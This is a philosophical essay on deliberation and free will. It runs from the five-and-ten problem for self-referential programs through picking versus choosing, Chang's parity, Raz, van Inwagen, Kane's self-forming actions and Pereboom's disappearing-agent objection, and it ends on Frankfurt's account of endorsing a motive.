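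A chess program can do this easily because it is not on the board. A program that has to reason about a world containing its own code can go badly wrong, as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency*. In the five-and-ten problem, a program can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which gives it whichever note it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect it to take the ten.

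The trouble comes from how the program's logic treats "if". An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so if the program does not take the ten, "if I take the ten I get nothing" counts as true. In a 1929 passage that Liu and Price quote, Ramsey says that "if I do *p*, *q* will result" amounts to "either not-*p* or *q*", but is peculiar in that the deliberator has the power to make one side of it true or false.

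Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". The program can prove P as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. If the program searches for long enough, it will find this proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the five.
3. It will then get 5, so the first half of P is true. It will not take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The program knows all the code involved, so it can prove this too.
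5. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. So there is a proof of P. The program finds it and takes the five.

The argument for step 5 uses a sentence L, constructed to be equivalent to "if there is a proof of L, then P is true". Suppose there is a proof of L. The system can check that proof, and so can prove that one exists. Combining this with L, it can prove P, so by step 4, P is true. Therefore, if there is a proof of L, P is true. This is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L and can also prove P.

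Every statement in this reasoning is true, including P, which is true because the program takes the five. The mistake is to use P to judge what *would* have happened if the program had taken the ten. The code of the world shows that it would have got ten dollars.

One proposed repair has the program search, before it compares the notes, for a proof that it will not take a particular note. If it finds such a proof, it takes that note immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe." The repair breaks the argument at step 2, because a proof of P no longer guarantees that the program will take the five.

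It also prevents the program from finding any proof of P, provided that its logic is consistent. The code of the world makes it easy to prove that if the program takes the ten, it gets 10. P implies that if it takes the ten, it gets 0. Both can be true only if it does not take the ten, so a proof of P would quickly lead to a proof that it will not take the ten. On finding that proof, the program would take the ten, and its logic would have proved something false about a computation that it can check step by step, which a consistent logic cannot do. So as long as the first search runs a little longer than the second, the program finds neither proof and takes the ten.

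This is the closest machine analogue of Gilboa's conflict. The program has to consider both notes, and it goes wrong when it proves too much about itself. After the repair, it cannot prove which note it will take until it has finished deciding, so both remain epistemically open to it. But it does not need the illusion that its choice is undetermined. An outsider who assumes that the program's logic is consistent can prove that it will take the ten, and it does so every time it runs.

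The repair works only for proofs. A program that reasons with probabilities might become almost certain that it will take the five without ever proving it. Its designers could make it occasionally try each action at random, but the result of a random action may be a poor guide to what would follow from a deliberate choice. McCarthy's method of cutting the wires avoids the trouble with "if" and gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. But it runs into difficulties when the same code is running somewhere else, for example because someone has copied the program to predict what it will do. Cutting the wires from only one copy treats the other copy's decision as fixed whatever the first one chooses, although both run the same code and so reach the same decision.

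## Choices that reasons leave unsettled

Decision theory gives little guidance to someone whose two best options are equally good. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The ass is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, though it does not appear in his surviving works. It reasons badly, because it has an excellent reason to eat one pile or the other. It is less clear what a person is doing when she takes one of two things without any reason to prefer it.

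### Picking and choosing

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gives a more ordinary example. Someone holds out a bowl of candies that look identical. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. People take a candy in this situation without trouble. But if choosing means choosing for a reason, and that requires a preference, it seems that you cannot rationally choose. Leibniz drew this conclusion, writing that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice".

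In 1977 Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this *picking*. They kept "choosing" for cases in which differences in a person's preferences determine what she takes, according to a definition that Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, also distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch, where a person suspects that one candy is better, and from tossing a coin, where she lets the toss determine what she takes.

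Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. A shopper who chose one brand of soup over another can say what was better about it, but if she picked one of forty identical cans, she can say only why she wanted soup and why it was not worth comparing the cans further.

This suggests that a picker exercises agency mostly before the pick. The shopper sees that she has a reason to take a can and no reason to keep looking. After that, she could just as well follow habit, take the nearest can or flip a coin. A vending machine with two columns of the same drink also has to release one can, and some philosophers make a similar point about AI programs that break ties. Many brain studies of free choice have examined only the arbitrary pick.

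Ullmann-Margalit, more ambitiously, suggests that picking may underlie what people are. People choose on the basis of preferences and can often justify one preference by another, but the justifications have to stop somewhere, perhaps at something they hold for no further reason. It doesn't follow that they *picked* it. Ana, the doctor with the two job offers, came to love her father by growing up with him, not by picking that love from a range of equally good attitudes.

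Picking also differs from Ana's decision in a way that matters for agency, because the shopper's pick does not settle which reason she acts on. She has the same reason to take either can. Ana has different reasons for taking the hospital post and the research post, so by choosing a job she also settles whether to act for her father's sake or for the sake of her work.

If the two posts were equally good, Ana could sensibly toss a coin and stop worrying. *Difficult Choices* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2007) argues that rational choice theory allows no other attitude. If the aim is to maximise some value, a choice can be difficult to calculate but not difficult in principle. But Ana's choice seems likely to stay difficult after she has calculated all she can.

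### The small-improvement argument

There is a way to test whether Ana's posts are equally good. Suppose she has compared them carefully and thinks that neither is better. The research institute then raises its salary offer slightly. If she had been facing two identical cans of soup, a small discount on one would have settled the matter. But the pay rise does not make the research post better than the hospital post, and she is as torn as before. The argument goes like this:

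1. The research post is neither better nor worse than the hospital post.
2. The research post with the pay rise is better than the research post without it.
3. The research post with the pay rise is not better than the hospital post.
4. If the two original posts were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. By step 2, the research post with the pay rise would then be better than the hospital post, which contradicts step 3.
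5. So the original posts are not equally good, and by step 1 neither is better.

In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang (2017) traces the argument to a 1974 article by Ronald de Sousa. She adds that all its comparisons must be made in the same respect, in this case how good the job would be for Ana. Otherwise the extra money might be a bribe, irrelevant to what Ana was comparing.

The simplest reply is that one post is better, or that they are equal, and Ana can't tell. If so, a small pay rise would not settle her choice, because her uncertainty about the jobs is much larger than the rise. Chang answers with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to the diner right now. The diner tries both and finds that neither tastes better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still does not find it tastier than the sorbet. She is the authority on how things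 taste to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing.

Ana has no such authority over how long her father will live or how her research will go. Chang answers that people in such cases need only *practical certainty*. Someone on her way to work can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights without knowing that she did. She would need to be much surer that she had not left her baby in a hot car. Chang admits that practical certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake. A great deal is at stake for Ana, so ignorance still explains her difficulty better than it explains the diner's.

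### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Joseph Raz takes the argument to show that some options cannot be compared. He calls them "incommensurable", but Chang uses that word for options that have no common unit of measurement, and calls options that cannot be ranked at all "incomparable". Options without a common unit can sometimes still be ranked. For example, a lifetime's achievement plainly contributes more to a good life than a slice of pie does, even though no unit measures both contributions.

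Chang thinks the posts are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, *parity*, besides better, worse and equally good. The small-improvement argument alone cannot show this, because it is consistent with incomparability. *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) therefore adds the chaining argument. It starts with a research post so bad that the hospital post is clearly better, then improves the research post's laboratory in tiny steps until the post matches the one the institute has offered Ana. Chang holds that a tiny improvement in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable. If so, the hospital and institute posts are comparable, though none of the three usual relations holds between them.

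Chang's argument looks like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap but removing enough grains does. She denies that her argument has the same flaw, but someone who believes in incomparability can still say that comparability fades gradually as the post improves.

Chang explains parity by distinguishing the size of a difference from its direction. If one post is better, the difference between them has a size and favours one side. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is real but favours neither. She compares two student essays that both deserve a B, one original but poorly developed and the other solid but unoriginal. Chang also matches each relation to a response:

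| How the options compare | Does the difference favour one? | Does the difference have a size? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes | Choose the better one |
| Equally good | No | No | Pick either |
| On a par | No | Yes | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to assess | There is no difference to assess | "Plump" for one, without guidance from reason |

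John Broome offers a third diagnosis in "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997). He suggests that "better" is vague, so "the research post is better" may be neither true nor false, just as "he is bald" may be neither when said of a man with thinning hair. If the research post's salary could be set anywhere from very low to very high, the hospital post would be better at the lowest salaries and the research post at the highest. In between, neither seems better, and it is hard to believe that this range ends at an exact salary.

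Raz and Chang both think that in the middle of this zone it is false that either post is better. If so, and if the zone had a blurred edge, then near the top it would still be false that the hospital post is better, but not quite false that the research post is. Broome thinks this asymmetry would make the research post better, so the zone could not have a blurred edge. Since a sharp edge is implausible, he concludes that the whole zone is vague. An opponent can reply that the asymmetry only makes it harder to deny that the research post is better, and does not make it better.

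Chang has a different reply. A barber who offers bald men a discount can draw the line wherever he likes, and nothing important about a borderline customer remains to be settled. If Ana decided to use "better" so that it applied to the research post, she would still wonder which job to take. In a later essay Chang calls this remaining question a "resolutional remainder". But not all vague cases are like the barber's. It may be vague exactly when a dying patient is dead, and her doctors could not settle that as casually as the barber settles who is bald.

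### Raz on what reasons do

Ana's reasons may be enough for her to act on even if they favour neither post. In "Incommensurability and Agency" (1997), Raz contrasts two conceptions of human action. On the *rationalist* conception, reasons require actions, a person's desires are among her reasons, and people typically do what they think the strongest reasons support. On the *classical* conception, which Raz prefers, reasons make options eligible. Often they make several eligible, and the will, which is separate from the reasons, selects one.

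Suppose Ana takes the hospital post because her father needs her. On the classical conception, that reason fully justifies her choice. If a friend asks why she did not go abroad for her research, she may have nothing to add, and this is not a failure of rationality. On the rationalist conception, having nothing to add suggests that she has overlooked something or that her case is a rare exception. Raz thinks such cases are common.

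Chang objects that choice between incomparable options cannot be rational. In Raz's example, someone can have a pear or a banana and wants the pear. Raz denies that wanting the pear is a reason to have it, but says that the want makes taking it intelligible when reason does not favour either fruit. Chang replies that if the want mattered from the start, it should already have counted towards the comparison, and counting it now counts it twice. If it did not matter from the start, she thinks, bringing it in changes what the choice is about.

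Raz can answer that the reasons have already made both fruits eligible, and that the want is the direction the person's will takes, not an extra reason for choosing the pear. Chang recognises that his view rests on the idea that a rational choice needs only a reason for it and no overall reason against it. She thinks it also needs a comparison of the options. Without one, she says, a person is like the young man in Sartre's example who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. According to Sartre, no reasons or values exist before the young man chooses, so reason cannot guide him.

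Ana's position seems better than that. Her father's need counts in favour of the hospital post even if no one can compare that post with a research career, and she can act on that need. So a person can be guided by a reason without being guided by a comparison. But it is unclear, on Raz's view, what the will contributes. According to Pećnjak and Anić, van Inwagen says that a deliberator whose reasons are equally good adds "the extra something". Unless someone can say more about what this is, it could be an inner coin toss.

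### Committing and drifting

Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons. *Given* reasons come from facts outside the will, such as the father's need for help, while *will-based* reasons come from the agent's own act of commitment. She thinks that when given reasons are on a par, a person can commit to some feature of one option and thereby make that feature a new reason for her.

So Ana might commit to caring for her father. His need was already a given reason to take the hospital post. After her commitment, his need is also a will-based reason, and she may have most reason overall to go home. Another doctor with the same offers and attachments might commit to her research and have most reason to go abroad.

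Chang compares a commitment of this kind to stipulating what a word will mean, which makes sense only if people can give words meanings. She does not think it reduces to a desire, a plan or an intention. It also differs from a promise, because nobody else has to accept it and it binds Ana less, since she can withdraw it the next moment if she can no longer stand behind it.

Ana could instead drift into the hospital post because it is safer or because her family expects it, without committing to either reason. Chang counts drifting as a rational response too. A drifter acts intentionally but does not give herself a new reason. Chang thinks both committing and drifting help make a person the particular rational agent she is, even in small matters like how to wear her hair.

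Chang also says it would be irrational to choose between two careers on a par by tossing a coin, which fits awkwardly with what she says about drifting. If Ana may rationally take the path of least resistance, it is not clear why she may not rationally follow the coin. Perhaps the drifter at least responds to some feature of the job, though by hypothesis the features that favor the other job are no weaker.

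On Chang's picture, the agent has a part in choosing between reasons that she does not have in picking, but this does not require leeway. Chang says the freedom she has in mind is that of determining, within limits, what one has most reason to do, which need not involve being a first cause. Ana could have this freedom even if the past fixed which commitment she would make.

### Whether a commitment can justify itself

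Chang's account may seem to let agents justify their choices too easily. Michael Bratman raised a similar worry in the 1980s about the idea that intending to do something gives a person a reason to do it. He called this bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. If Ana can justify going abroad by committing to it, a thief could apparently justify a robbery the same way.

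Chang answers the case of the thief by limiting when will-based reasons can arise. They help to settle what to do only when the given reasons are on a par, and the given reasons against robbing people are usually much stronger than those in favour. She raises a similar objection to Kantians who hold that the will is the only source of practical reasons. Without further constraints, she says, their view would let people will themselves reasons to maim and murder.

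This answers the worry about monstrous commitments but not the worry about self-justification. Ana will have most reason to take whichever post she commits to, but she had no decisive reason to commit to that one rather than the other. The arbitrary step is now the commitment instead of the choice of job. Chang could reply that stipulating a meaning is arbitrary in the same way. A mathematician can use any letter for an unknown quantity, but once she has chosen one, she can make mistakes in using it. Likewise, while Ana's commitment stands, taking the research post would be a mistake. The comparison is less reassuring when she is tempted to go abroad, because she can avoid the mistake by withdrawing the commitment.

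The small-improvement argument raises another difficulty. A pay rise gives Ana a new reason to go abroad but does not make going abroad the better choice, which was the evidence that the posts were not equally good. Chang must therefore explain why a will-based reason can decide between the posts when an ordinary one does not. If it is simply a very heavy reason, she must explain where its weight comes from. She might say instead that it is not added to the same scale, since on her view will-based reasons apply only after the given reasons have failed to settle the matter. But then the commitment works rather like Raz's will, which also selects among options that reasons have left eligible. The main difference is that Chang thinks the selection creates a new reason.

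### Van Inwagen on when the will is free

Raz and Chang both think that agents play a special role when reasons don't settle what to do. In "When Is the Will Free?" (1989), van Inwagen argues that people are hardly ever free at any other time. Robert Kane, another libertarian, also gives special importance to decisions in which people are torn.

Van Inwagen's version of the Consequence Argument uses a rule he calls Beta. Under this rule, if nobody has a choice about whether *p* is true, and nobody has a choice about whether *q* is true if *p* is, then nobody has a choice about whether *q* is true. He applies the rule twice, first to the distant past and then to the laws of nature.

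He then applies a version of Beta that concerns what one person has a choice about *now*, and he does not assume determinism. The clearest example in *When the Will Is Free* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992) is Nightingale, who is anxiously waiting for a telephone call. When the phone rings, he has no desire at all not to answer it.

1. Nightingale now has no choice about the fact that he very much wants to answer and has no contrary desire.
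2. He now has no choice about the fact that if he is in that state, he will answer.
3. So he now has no choice about whether he will answer.

Van Inwagen argues in the same way about acts a person considers morally indefensible and has no wish to do, and about acts that seem the obvious thing to do. That covers most of what people do and leaves three kinds of case: choices between things that are interchangeable or nearly so, conflicts between duty and inclination, and conflicts between incommensurable values. Even the first may not count, since Speaks (2009), in *The scope of free will*, takes van Inwagen to deny that people have a choice between interchangeable things, apparently because they have no basis for choosing. Ana's decision would be free on either reading, because she has to settle which of two very different values will guide her.

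If van Inwagen is right, the openness claim is false of most decisions. People often rationally decide to do what seems to them the only sensible thing, and on his view they could not have done anything else in such cases. This is uncomfortable for libertarians who hoped that every rational choice is free.

### Whether free choices are that rare

Fischer and Ravizza first deny that incompatibilists need Beta. They argue for incompatibilism from two other principles: nobody can act in such a way that the past would have been different, and nobody can act in such a way that the laws would have been different. If they are right, a libertarian can reject Beta and avoid van Inwagen's conclusion.

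They also challenge the second step of the argument about Nightingale. It may be impossible to let the phone ring *while having no desire to*, just as it is impossible to stand while sitting, but someone who is sitting can usually stand up. Nightingale might start to wonder whether he has to answer at once, and let the phone ring five times to prove that he does not. If he can form that desire and act on it, he can let the phone ring, even if he never does.

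They say the same about indefensible acts. Augustine recalled stealing pears as a boy because it was wrong, and Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov murders a pawnbroker to find out whether he dares. Fischer and Ravizza grant that some people are unable to do some acts, and they believe Daniel Dennett when he says that he could not torture an innocent person for a small sum. But they reject the step from "only a mad person would do this" to "only a mad person could do it", because being able to do such a thing does not make someone mad, just as being able to drink too much does not make someone a drunk.

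Van Inwagen replied that motives of this kind are seldom available, and that even when they are, people may have no choice about acquiring them. In *A Regress Argument for Restrictive Incompatibilism*, Vander Laan (2001) quotes this reply and supports it with a regress. He assumes that nobody performs an action without first having some desire to perform it. To let the phone ring, Nightingale needs a desire to let it ring. To produce that desire by his own action, he first needs a desire to produce it, and so on. He rarely has any of these desires, and he cannot form the whole series, because it is endless and its members soon become too complicated for anyone to have. *Acting otherwise in a fixed moment* (2011) also argues that Fischer and Ravizza's response fails.

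The regress works against the idea that people can summon a new desire whenever they like. A libertarian could reply that Nightingale didn't need to summon the desire, because the thought of letting the phone ring might simply have occurred to him. But then his freedom depends on which thoughts happen to occur to him. Compatibilists can avoid the problem by saying that he would have let the phone ring if he had wanted to, and that this is enough for freedom.

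Neither side's argument settles how often people are free. Vander Laan reports van Inwagen's unpublished estimate that most people are free about three times a week, and points out that even someone who was free 32 times a day, for less than a minute each time, would be free for under four per cent of her waking hours. These figures depend on how often people have conflicting desires, and Fischer and Ravizza suspect that conflicts are at least as common as the clear cases. Someone trying to quit smoking may face a conflict between duty and inclination many times an hour.

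How often people choose freely matters because van Inwagen also ties responsibility to free choice. He allows that people can be responsible for something they could not avoid at the time, as a drunk driver can be, but only if they could have prevented it earlier. Fischer and Ravizza describe Betty, who grew up mildly patriotic in a small town without ever having to think about it. On her first trip abroad, a foreign agent mistakes her for a soldier with secrets to sell, and she refuses him at once. On van Inwagen's view, she could not have accepted. No earlier free choice made her patriotic, so she seems not to be responsible for refusing. Van Inwagen could reply that many small conflicts in her childhood formed her character, but the more of these he finds, the less rare free choice becomes.

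## What makes a choice between reasons the agent's own

Suppose Ana takes the hospital post because her father needs her. Her reasons for going abroad were about as strong, so the strength of her reasons does not explain why she acted on this one. If a chance event in her brain settled the choice, it seems less her own than if she did something to settle it. Libertarians usually look for her contribution in an undetermined choice, while compatibilists look for it in how her motives are organised, which could be the same even if the past fixed what she would do.

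### Selecting and weighting reasons

Searle thinks there is a gap between a person's reasons and her decision, and that the person herself fills it. Tuomela quotes him as saying that in free rational action "all effective reasons are made effective by the agent", who chooses which ones to act on. A collection of beliefs and desires could not make this choice, and in the symposium on his book Searle says he had to postulate a self to account for the gap.

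This fits the way people talk about mixed motives. If Ana wanted to help her father but was also afraid of failing abroad, Searle can say that she made the first consideration effective. But it is unclear what making a reason effective involves. Metapsychology's review of the book suggests that it may just mean having a further desire. Ana wants to help her father, and she also wants that desire to be the one that moves her. If so, her "selection" is one more desire among the causes of her action, and the self has no further role. The review admits that this explanation threatens a regress, since one could ask what made the further desire effective.

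In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick thought that a deliberator gives her reasons their exact weights by deciding, rather than discovering weights they already have. *Indeterminist Free Will* (McCall and Lowe 2005) quotes him as saying that "the weights of reasons are inchoate until the decision". If Ana decides to go home, she makes her father's need outweigh her research, and if she decides to go abroad, she does the reverse.

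Nozick compared these weights to legal precedents. Suppose that a year later a colleague invites Ana on a six-month research trip. She once gave her father's care more weight than her research, so she has a standard to apply, though she can overturn it for good reason. A shopper who picks one of forty identical cans sets no such precedent, so Nozick's view explains why choosing between reasons can shape a person when picking does not.

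Timothy O'Connor objected that weights which exist only once the decision is made cannot explain how Ana controlled it, because they are among its results. McCall and Lowe agree, and they move the weighting back into the deliberation. In their example, adapted from Robert Kane, Jane is choosing between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Colorado. She leans towards Hawaii because she prefers surfing to rafting, then towards Colorado because of a photograph of the Grand Canyon, and finally back to Hawaii because a beach house costs less than two weeks of riding. At each turn she judges how much a consideration should count. The process is undetermined, but Jane can give a friend her reason for every change of mind, and McCall and Lowe conclude that her judgement controls the process throughout.

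### Kane's two efforts

*Libertarianism* (Kane 2009) gives the most detailed libertarian account of decisions like Ana's. Kane defines free will as the power to be the ultimate creator of one's own purposes. On this view, if a person's character is enough to explain what she does, she must be partly responsible for that character through her earlier choices. Those choices may come from a still earlier character. To avoid an infinite regress, Kane says that some of them must have had no sufficient cause or motive, and he calls these "self-forming actions".

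On this view, most free actions can be determined. Even if Ana's character makes it certain that she will refuse to falsify results, her refusal can still be an act of her own free will if she helped to form that character. Self-forming actions happen when people are torn. Kane's usual example is a businesswoman who is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees an assault in an alley. She is torn between stopping to get help, out of conscience, and going on, out of ambition.

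Kane suggests that two networks of nerve cells are active in the businesswoman's brain, one processing her reasons for stopping and the other her reasons for going on. Each disturbs the other, and the disturbance is undetermined. He compares this to solving a mathematical problem in a noisy room. The noise may make it uncertain whether someone will find the answer, but if she concentrates and finds it, the solution is her own achievement. The businesswoman is working on two problems at once, and the noise that hinders each effort comes from her own wish to succeed in the other. Whichever network first reaches the threshold for a choice, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts.

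If Ana's decision is like this, she is trying both to put her father first by going home and to put her work first by going abroad. Whichever she chooses, she succeeds at something she was trying to do, so neither choice would be an accident.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* doubts that people do this. Someone can try to decide *whether* to go home, but it is unclear what trying to decide *to* go home would be, and trying to make two incompatible choices at once seems irrational. Kane answers that the brain processes many things in parallel. It does, but it also processes colour and movement this way, and we would not call these two efforts by the person who is looking. A better defence is that torn people do argue both sides to themselves in earnest, but it is still odd to say that Ana is trying to *conclude* in favour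 of both.

Kane also says that in choosing, a person comes to want to act on the chosen reason more than on the others. This resembles Nozick's view and has the same problem with timing. Ana's control over a choice depends on what produces it, and the stronger wish comes after the choice.

### A thousand replays

Suppose Ana's decision is undetermined. God returns the universe a thousand times to exactly its state just before she decided, and each time lets events run on. She takes the hospital post in 600 runs and the research post in 400. In van Inwagen's original version of this thought experiment, Alice is deciding whether to lie. He thought that anyone watching the runs would become convinced that the next outcome is a matter of chance.

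Ana goes home in run 731 and abroad in run 732, and she controls a good deal in both. Nobody forces her, she does what she decides to do, and she acts on a consideration she thinks is good. Her reasons also help explain the figure of 600. If her father had been in good health, perhaps only 50 runs would have ended at the hospital. She may even have helped to bring the figure about, since, as Alfred Mele points out, people's past actions shape the chances of their later ones. If Ana had visited home less over the years, she might now be less inclined to return.

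But nothing she controls seems to explain why run 732 came out differently from run 731. Her beliefs, wishes, character and thoughts were the same in both until the moment of decision. The critic concludes that the difference is luck.

Christopher Franklin denies this. On his view, Ana's interest in her research explains her going abroad if it made her more likely to go and then caused her to go. That seems right as an answer to "Why did she go abroad?" It is less convincing as an answer to "Why did she go abroad *rather than home*?", because her interest was just as strong in run 731.

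In a deterministic world, all thousand runs would end the same way. If Ana always went home, it would always be because of her father's need, and her state beforehand would fully explain why she had not gone abroad instead. So indeterminism, which was supposed to give her more control, can seem to give her less. Kane replies that she gains a different kind of control, which she can exercise either by going home or by going abroad. This is hard to accept because she does not seem to control which of the two she does in a given run.

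*Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* poses the challenge without the words "luck" or "chance", by asking libertarians how a free choice differs from an openly randomised outcome. Suppose Ana had handed the decision to a machine with a 60 per cent chance of printing "hospital". One difference is her motivating reason. With the machine, she would take the hospital post rather than the other because of what it printed, whereas in run 731 she takes it because her father needs her. This difference is real, but it concerns the reason she acts on once the matter is settled. It does not show that she had more to do with settling it in run 731.

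Kane's main reply is that chance does not excuse people who succeed in what they are trying to do. He imagines three assassins, each of whom kills a prime minister. Undetermined events in their nerves gave the first a 50 per cent chance of hitting his target and the second an 80 per cent chance, while the third was certain to hit. It would be absurd to sentence them to fifty, eighty and a hundred years. The first assassin had less control over whether the prime minister died, but he is just as guilty. Kane says Ana is likewise fully responsible for going abroad in run 732, even though she might have gone home.

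The assassin examples are a good answer to the claim that no one can be responsible for an undetermined outcome. But the assassins are less like Ana than they seem, because each had one aim and chance could only thwart it. A closer case is an assassin who would be glad to kill either of two ministers and whose rifle swerves at random between them. He is guilty of murdering whichever one he hits. But he did not settle which one that would be, and Ana's contribution was supposed to be settling between two things she wants.

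Randolph Clarke and Mele also object that Ana's two efforts can help to make her choice free only if she makes them freely, just as the man who hits his target is responsible partly because he was free in *trying* to hit it. But Kane's account was meant to explain free choice in terms of such efforts. Kane accepts that people must be responsible for their efforts and says that earlier free choices have shaped them. That reply doesn't cover a person's earliest choices. Mele thinks the problem is smaller for those choices, because small children have only a little responsibility. A boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves some credit, even if he might have snatched it. The example is persuasive, but a critic can answer that it shows only how readily people give credit, whatever caused the boy's decision.

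McCall and Lowe expect Jane's replays to vary too, with perhaps 452 ending in Hawaii and 548 in Colorado. They deny that this is chance, since she has reasons at every step and her leanings change gradually. But two runs that start from the same state and end differently must diverge at some point. There, Jane gives the beach house slightly more weight in one run than in the other, and nothing about her beforehand explains the difference. Spreading the indeterminism over an evening makes each deviation smaller, but it doesn't give her control over their combined effect.

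Other philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Mele, have explored putting the indeterminism earlier, in what comes to mind. It might be undetermined, for example, whether Ana will remember her father's voice on the telephone. Whatever she remembers, she then judges which post is better, and her judgement determines her decision. The thousand runs can still divide 600 to 400, but in every run she decides in line with her own judgement. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this seems to abandon the reason for being an incompatibilist. It was not up to Ana whether the memory came, or whether the decision would follow if it did, so by the kind of rule that van Inwagen calls Beta, the decision was not up to her either.

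### The disappearing agent

Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, thinks that talk of luck misses the deepest problem with theories like Kane's. On these theories only events are causes, such as Ana's wanting to help her father or her believing that the hospital post would let her do so. If these events make her equally likely to take each post, they do not settle which one she takes. Since nothing else is a cause, Ana does not settle it either, and in this sense the agent disappears from the decision. Pereboom uses equal chances only to make the problem vivid, and he thinks that it arises just as much when the chances are 600 to 400.

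Mark Balaguer has a deflationary answer. His character Ralph is torn between staying in Mayberry, where he could marry Robbi Anna, and moving to New York, where he hopes to play for the Giants. Ralph just decides to move. If God replayed the decision, Ralph would sometimes stay, but in every replay it would be Ralph who decided, consciously and on purpose. Balaguer thinks nobody could have more authorship than this over a torn decision. In *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"*, Clarke similarly argues that making the decision settles the matter, so his example agent, Ana, settles it because she makes the decision. Nothing settled it earlier, and nothing further is necessary once she has decided.

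Pereboom replies that "settle" can fairly be used this way, but he uses it to mean an exercise of control in which the agent determines, and makes the difference to, which action occurs. Kane and similar libertarians think control consists in causing things. A decision does not cause itself, so pointing to the decision does not show how Ana controlled it.

Pereboom's notion of settling may require too much or too little. He offers a sufficient condition meant to cover deterministic cases, on which an agent settles whether an action occurs if certain reasons of hers cause it and the absence of those reasons would not have caused it. In run 731, Ana's wish to help her father causes her to go home, and its absence would not have. Read literally, the condition implies that she settles whether she goes home, even though this was undetermined. Pereboom could add that her reasons must also *determine*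 the outcome, but that would build into the notion just what his opponents deny is necessary. Mele (2024) also criticizes the notion of settling in *On a Disappearing Agent Argument*.

Some libertarians respond to Pereboom's claim that the agent is missing by adding her to the causes of her choice. According to O'Connor, Ana herself, who is a lasting thing rather than an event, causes her intention to take the hospital post. She acts for her father's sake if the intention she causes is an intention to take the post in order to help him. Helen Steward also holds that agents are causes, but she allows that events, such as recognising a reason, also play a part.

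Appealing to agent causation does not obviously remove the luck. In 600 runs Ana causes a decision to go home, in 400 she causes a decision to go abroad, and nothing beforehand explains the difference. A defender can reply that the difference lies in how she uses her free will, and that causing a decision in this way just is settling it. Readers will probably judge this reply by whether "Ana caused it" seems to explain the difference or only to label it. Some agent-causal theorists think that all causes are fundamentally things, not events. If so, an electron can also be an undetermined cause of what it does, and Ana's freedom must lie in something else, such as her purposes.

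Pereboom thinks agent causation would solve his problem but doubts it exists. Suppose a thousand doctors are in states like Ana's, and the laws of physics give each a 60 per cent chance of making the movements involved in accepting a hospital post. About 600 should accept, with a 95 per cent chance of a total between 570 and 630. If each doctor, rather than physics, settles whether she accepts, it would be a wild coincidence for the totals to keep matching the physical odds. An agent-causalist might reply that the doctors' reasons incline them in just these proportions, but then it is harder to say what the doctors add to those inclinations.

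### Reasons as causes

Compatibilists can avoid the luck objection by holding that Ana's reasons determine her decision, but they still have to explain what makes the decision hers. Most begin with Davidson's view that motivating reasons are causes. On his theory, Ana's desire to help her father and her belief that the hospital post will let her do so cause her to intend to take the post, and that intention causes her to sign the contract.

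The theory needs a qualification, which Davidson illustrated in 1973 with a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands shake and he lets go. His desire and belief caused the very movement they would justify, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Likewise, Ana might be so moved by the thought of helping her father that her hand jerks and clicks "accept" on the hospital's website. Davidson said that the causes must work "in the right way" but despaired of spelling out what that was. Later writers have suggested that the intention must guide the movement, so that the person would adjust it if something went wrong. This excludes the jerk, but "guide" seems to be another word for what an agent does, which the theory was supposed to explain.

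Libertarians who reject causal theories can appeal to the agent's intentions instead. In Carl Ginet's example, a woman wants to get her glasses from a room where a friend is asleep. She also wants to wake him because she would like his company. Ginet thinks that when she goes in, she does so for the glasses if she remembers wanting them and intends her action to satisfy that want. If she has no such intention about waking her friend, she does not go in for that reason. On this view, her intention determines which reason she acts on, and neither desire has to cause her action.

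The objection is that her intention may not be what moved her. Suppose the wish for her glasses had no influence, and she went through the door because of her wish for company, of which she was fully aware. Most people would say that she was deceiving herself about the glasses. Similarly, Ana might intend to help her father by returning when only fear moves her to return. The causal theory explains this possibility well, and the possibility gives good grounds for thinking that a reason must help cause a choice for the choice to count as made for that reason.

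### Endorsing a motive

However, a choice does not seem to be the agent's own merely because her own motives caused it. If fear of failure causes Ana to go home, both the fear and the decision are hers, yet she might later feel that she had given in to the fear. Harry Frankfurt explained such cases in 1971 by pointing out that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants *not* to be moved by that desire. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he does not identify with. A willing addict has the same craving and is content to act on it. Frankfurt said that someone who did not care which of her desires moved her would not be a person, though she could still reason about how to get what she wanted.

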